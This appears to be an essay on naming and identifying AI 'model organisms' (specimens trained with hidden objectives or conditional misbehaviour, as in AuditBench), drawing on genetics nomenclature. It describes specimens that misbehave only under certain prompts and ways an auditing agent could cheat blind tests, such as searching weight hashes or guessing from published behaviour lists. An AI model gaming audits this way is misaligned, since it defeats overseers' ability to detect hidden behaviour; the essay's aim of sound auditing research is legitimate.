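
A mouse's name covers only what the mouse can pass on to its offspring. Diet, temperature and drugs go in the methods section. This division is harder to apply to AI specimens, because some show their behaviour only under particular conditions.

Sheshadri and colleagues' specimens are supposed to run with a system prompt, an instruction telling them they are PRISM-4. Qwen3 can write out its reasoning before it answers, but cds-jb trained the medical specimens with this feature switched off, so anyone who left it on would be testing them under conditions they were not trained for. The software that runs the model matters too. The auditing-agents repository contains a template that arranges each conversation into the format the model reads, and the owner uploaded it separately from the weights.

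The closest biological precedent is the suffix *ts*, which worm geneticists use for a mutation whose effect depends on temperature. A similar suffix could mark a specimen that misbehaves only with a particular system prompt, so that nobody mistakes it for harmless when it is dormant. The suffix could not specify the prompt, just as *ts* does not specify the temperature.

A prompt can be copied exactly, unlike the conditions in an animal house. A paper could publish a short file with the system prompt, template, sampling settings and software version, and cite the file's hash next to the specimen's name. Two laboratories with different results could then see whether they had used different models or only different settings. Authors would have to find out which default settings their software used.

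### Specimens without available weights

Some specimens consist only of a prompt. zmuhls (2026) describes the contents of *em-model-organisms* as "api-only python testbeds", meaning programs that send text to models on a company's servers. The repository is 146 kilobytes and contains no weights to hash.

A mouse that has been drugged keeps its strain name. Similarly, a prompted model is an existing model under special conditions, so a paper should cite the model and the exact prompt separately. Giving the combination a serial number would suggest that its maker had produced a new object, even though the same prompt can be tried on any model. This rule would leave prompted models without names of their own, although Hubinger and colleagues included them in their original proposal, but a naming scheme doesn't have to cover everything researchers study.

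Closed models are harder to name because a company that keeps a model's weights on its own servers can change or withdraw the model, and users cannot check whether a name still refers to the same weights. Biology has many names for things that no longer exist, such as fly genes known only from lost mutants, and those names still help people read old papers. But other laboratories could once obtain and examine those flies, while outsiders never had a closed model's weights.

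A company could publish a hash of the weights when it releases the model. This would be easy and would reveal nothing about the weights. If the company later opened its archive to an auditor, the auditor could confirm which model an old paper had tested. Until then, readers would have to take the company's word for it. If the company deleted the weights, anyone could at most build a similar specimen from an open model, as Anthropic did, and give it a new name to keep its results separate from the original's.

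### Blind codes

Researchers often test an auditing method by giving investigators a specimen and asking them to work out what is wrong with it. The four teams that examined Anthropic's original specimen did not know its hidden objective or how it had been trained. A specimen is useless for such a test if investigators can see a repository name like `qwen_32b_transcripts_only_then_redteam_low_animal_welfare`, because the name reveals what they are supposed to find.

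Leaving the behaviour out of the official name helps, but an investigator could still look up `L70-sd1Shes` in the register. A blind test therefore needs temporary codes that appear nowhere else. The organiser would assign them at random rather than in register order, because neighbouring specimens may share a behaviour. The organiser would keep the key and publish it after the test.

Geneticists have partial precedents for this. Mouse and worm curators can reserve names in confidence to protect unpublished work, and worm curators gave some genes temporary *tag* names until they knew enough to choose better ones. Neither practice was meant to hide a known answer from the person doing the experiment.

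A hash is the most reliable way to identify a specimen, but also the easiest way for an investigator to cheat. Some auditing methods need the weights, and anyone who has the file can calculate its hash and search for it. An organiser could keep the files on its own computers and let investigators use them only through approved tools, or use specimens that are not yet public. Saving the weights in another format would defeat a search for the hash, but not a comparison of the weights themselves. These precautions matter more when the investigator is an AI agent that can search the internet.

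Even the name of a collection can reveal too much. Sheshadri and colleagues let their agent make ten guesses about each specimen and counted a success if any of them was right. AuditBench has only 14 behaviours, all published, so an agent that had the list and picked ten at random would succeed 71% of the time (10/14) without examining the model. The best tool in the paper achieved 58.0%. There is no sign that the original agent had the list, but a newer model may have been trained on the paper. Sheshadri and colleagues also used six of the behaviours to develop their tools, which is another reason to want specimens nobody has seen. No naming scheme can make a published collection secret again, so blind tests will need a steady supply of new specimens.

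### Is a formal scheme worth it?

There is a good case for doing without a formal scheme. The field is young, and its researchers still disagree about what a model organism is. Rules written now might rely on distinctions that nobody cares about in two years. Specimens may also be used only briefly, because researchers will want to study failures in current models and will abandon specimens made from old ones. Geneticists have used Morgan's white-eyed allele for more than a century, and a fine-tuned Llama seems unlikely to stay in use that long.

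Existing tools may also be enough. An account name, a repository name and a commit hash already identify a set of files exactly, and a good model card can hold the other details. The medical specimens show how much a careful maker can record without a committee. Formal rules often fail. Few geneticists paid attention to the scheme of 1919, and papers in journals with strict rules on identifying materials identified them no better than papers in journals with loose rules.

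People usually reply that small fields are the easiest to organise. The worm naming rules date from when only 23 laboratories studied worm genetics, and more than 1,600 now use the same basic format. The mouse committee began with 31 known genes and two pages of rules. Both schemes changed later, but geneticists did not have to replace the early names wholesale.

This reply is only partly convincing. The schemes that failed also started early, so starting early is not enough. The worm laboratories also had advantages that AI researchers lack. All 23 worked on one species with one reference strain, and their representatives had agreed to the rules after meeting in person. The makers of AI specimens include companies, students and anonymous users, many of whom will never meet.

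On the other hand, there may already be more than a few specimens. A single Hugging Face account has 154 models, and other researchers are reusing them under names that don't distinguish the base model or the version. Model cards help only when makers fill them in, and some don't. Tools for recording these details exist, but nothing ensures that papers will include the ones readers need.

The case is therefore strongest for the parts of a scheme that need no agreement on terminology. Researchers could start citing the hashes of the specimen and its base model, along with the exact prompt, without waiting for anyone else. Maker's codes and serial numbers need a register, which would make sense to start when several groups are willing to use it. Prefixes for the kind of training can wait until researchers know which differences in training matter most. Many makers will never have heard of the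 rules, so the scheme should rely on software where possible. For example, software could record a base model's revision automatically whenever someone trains an adapter.
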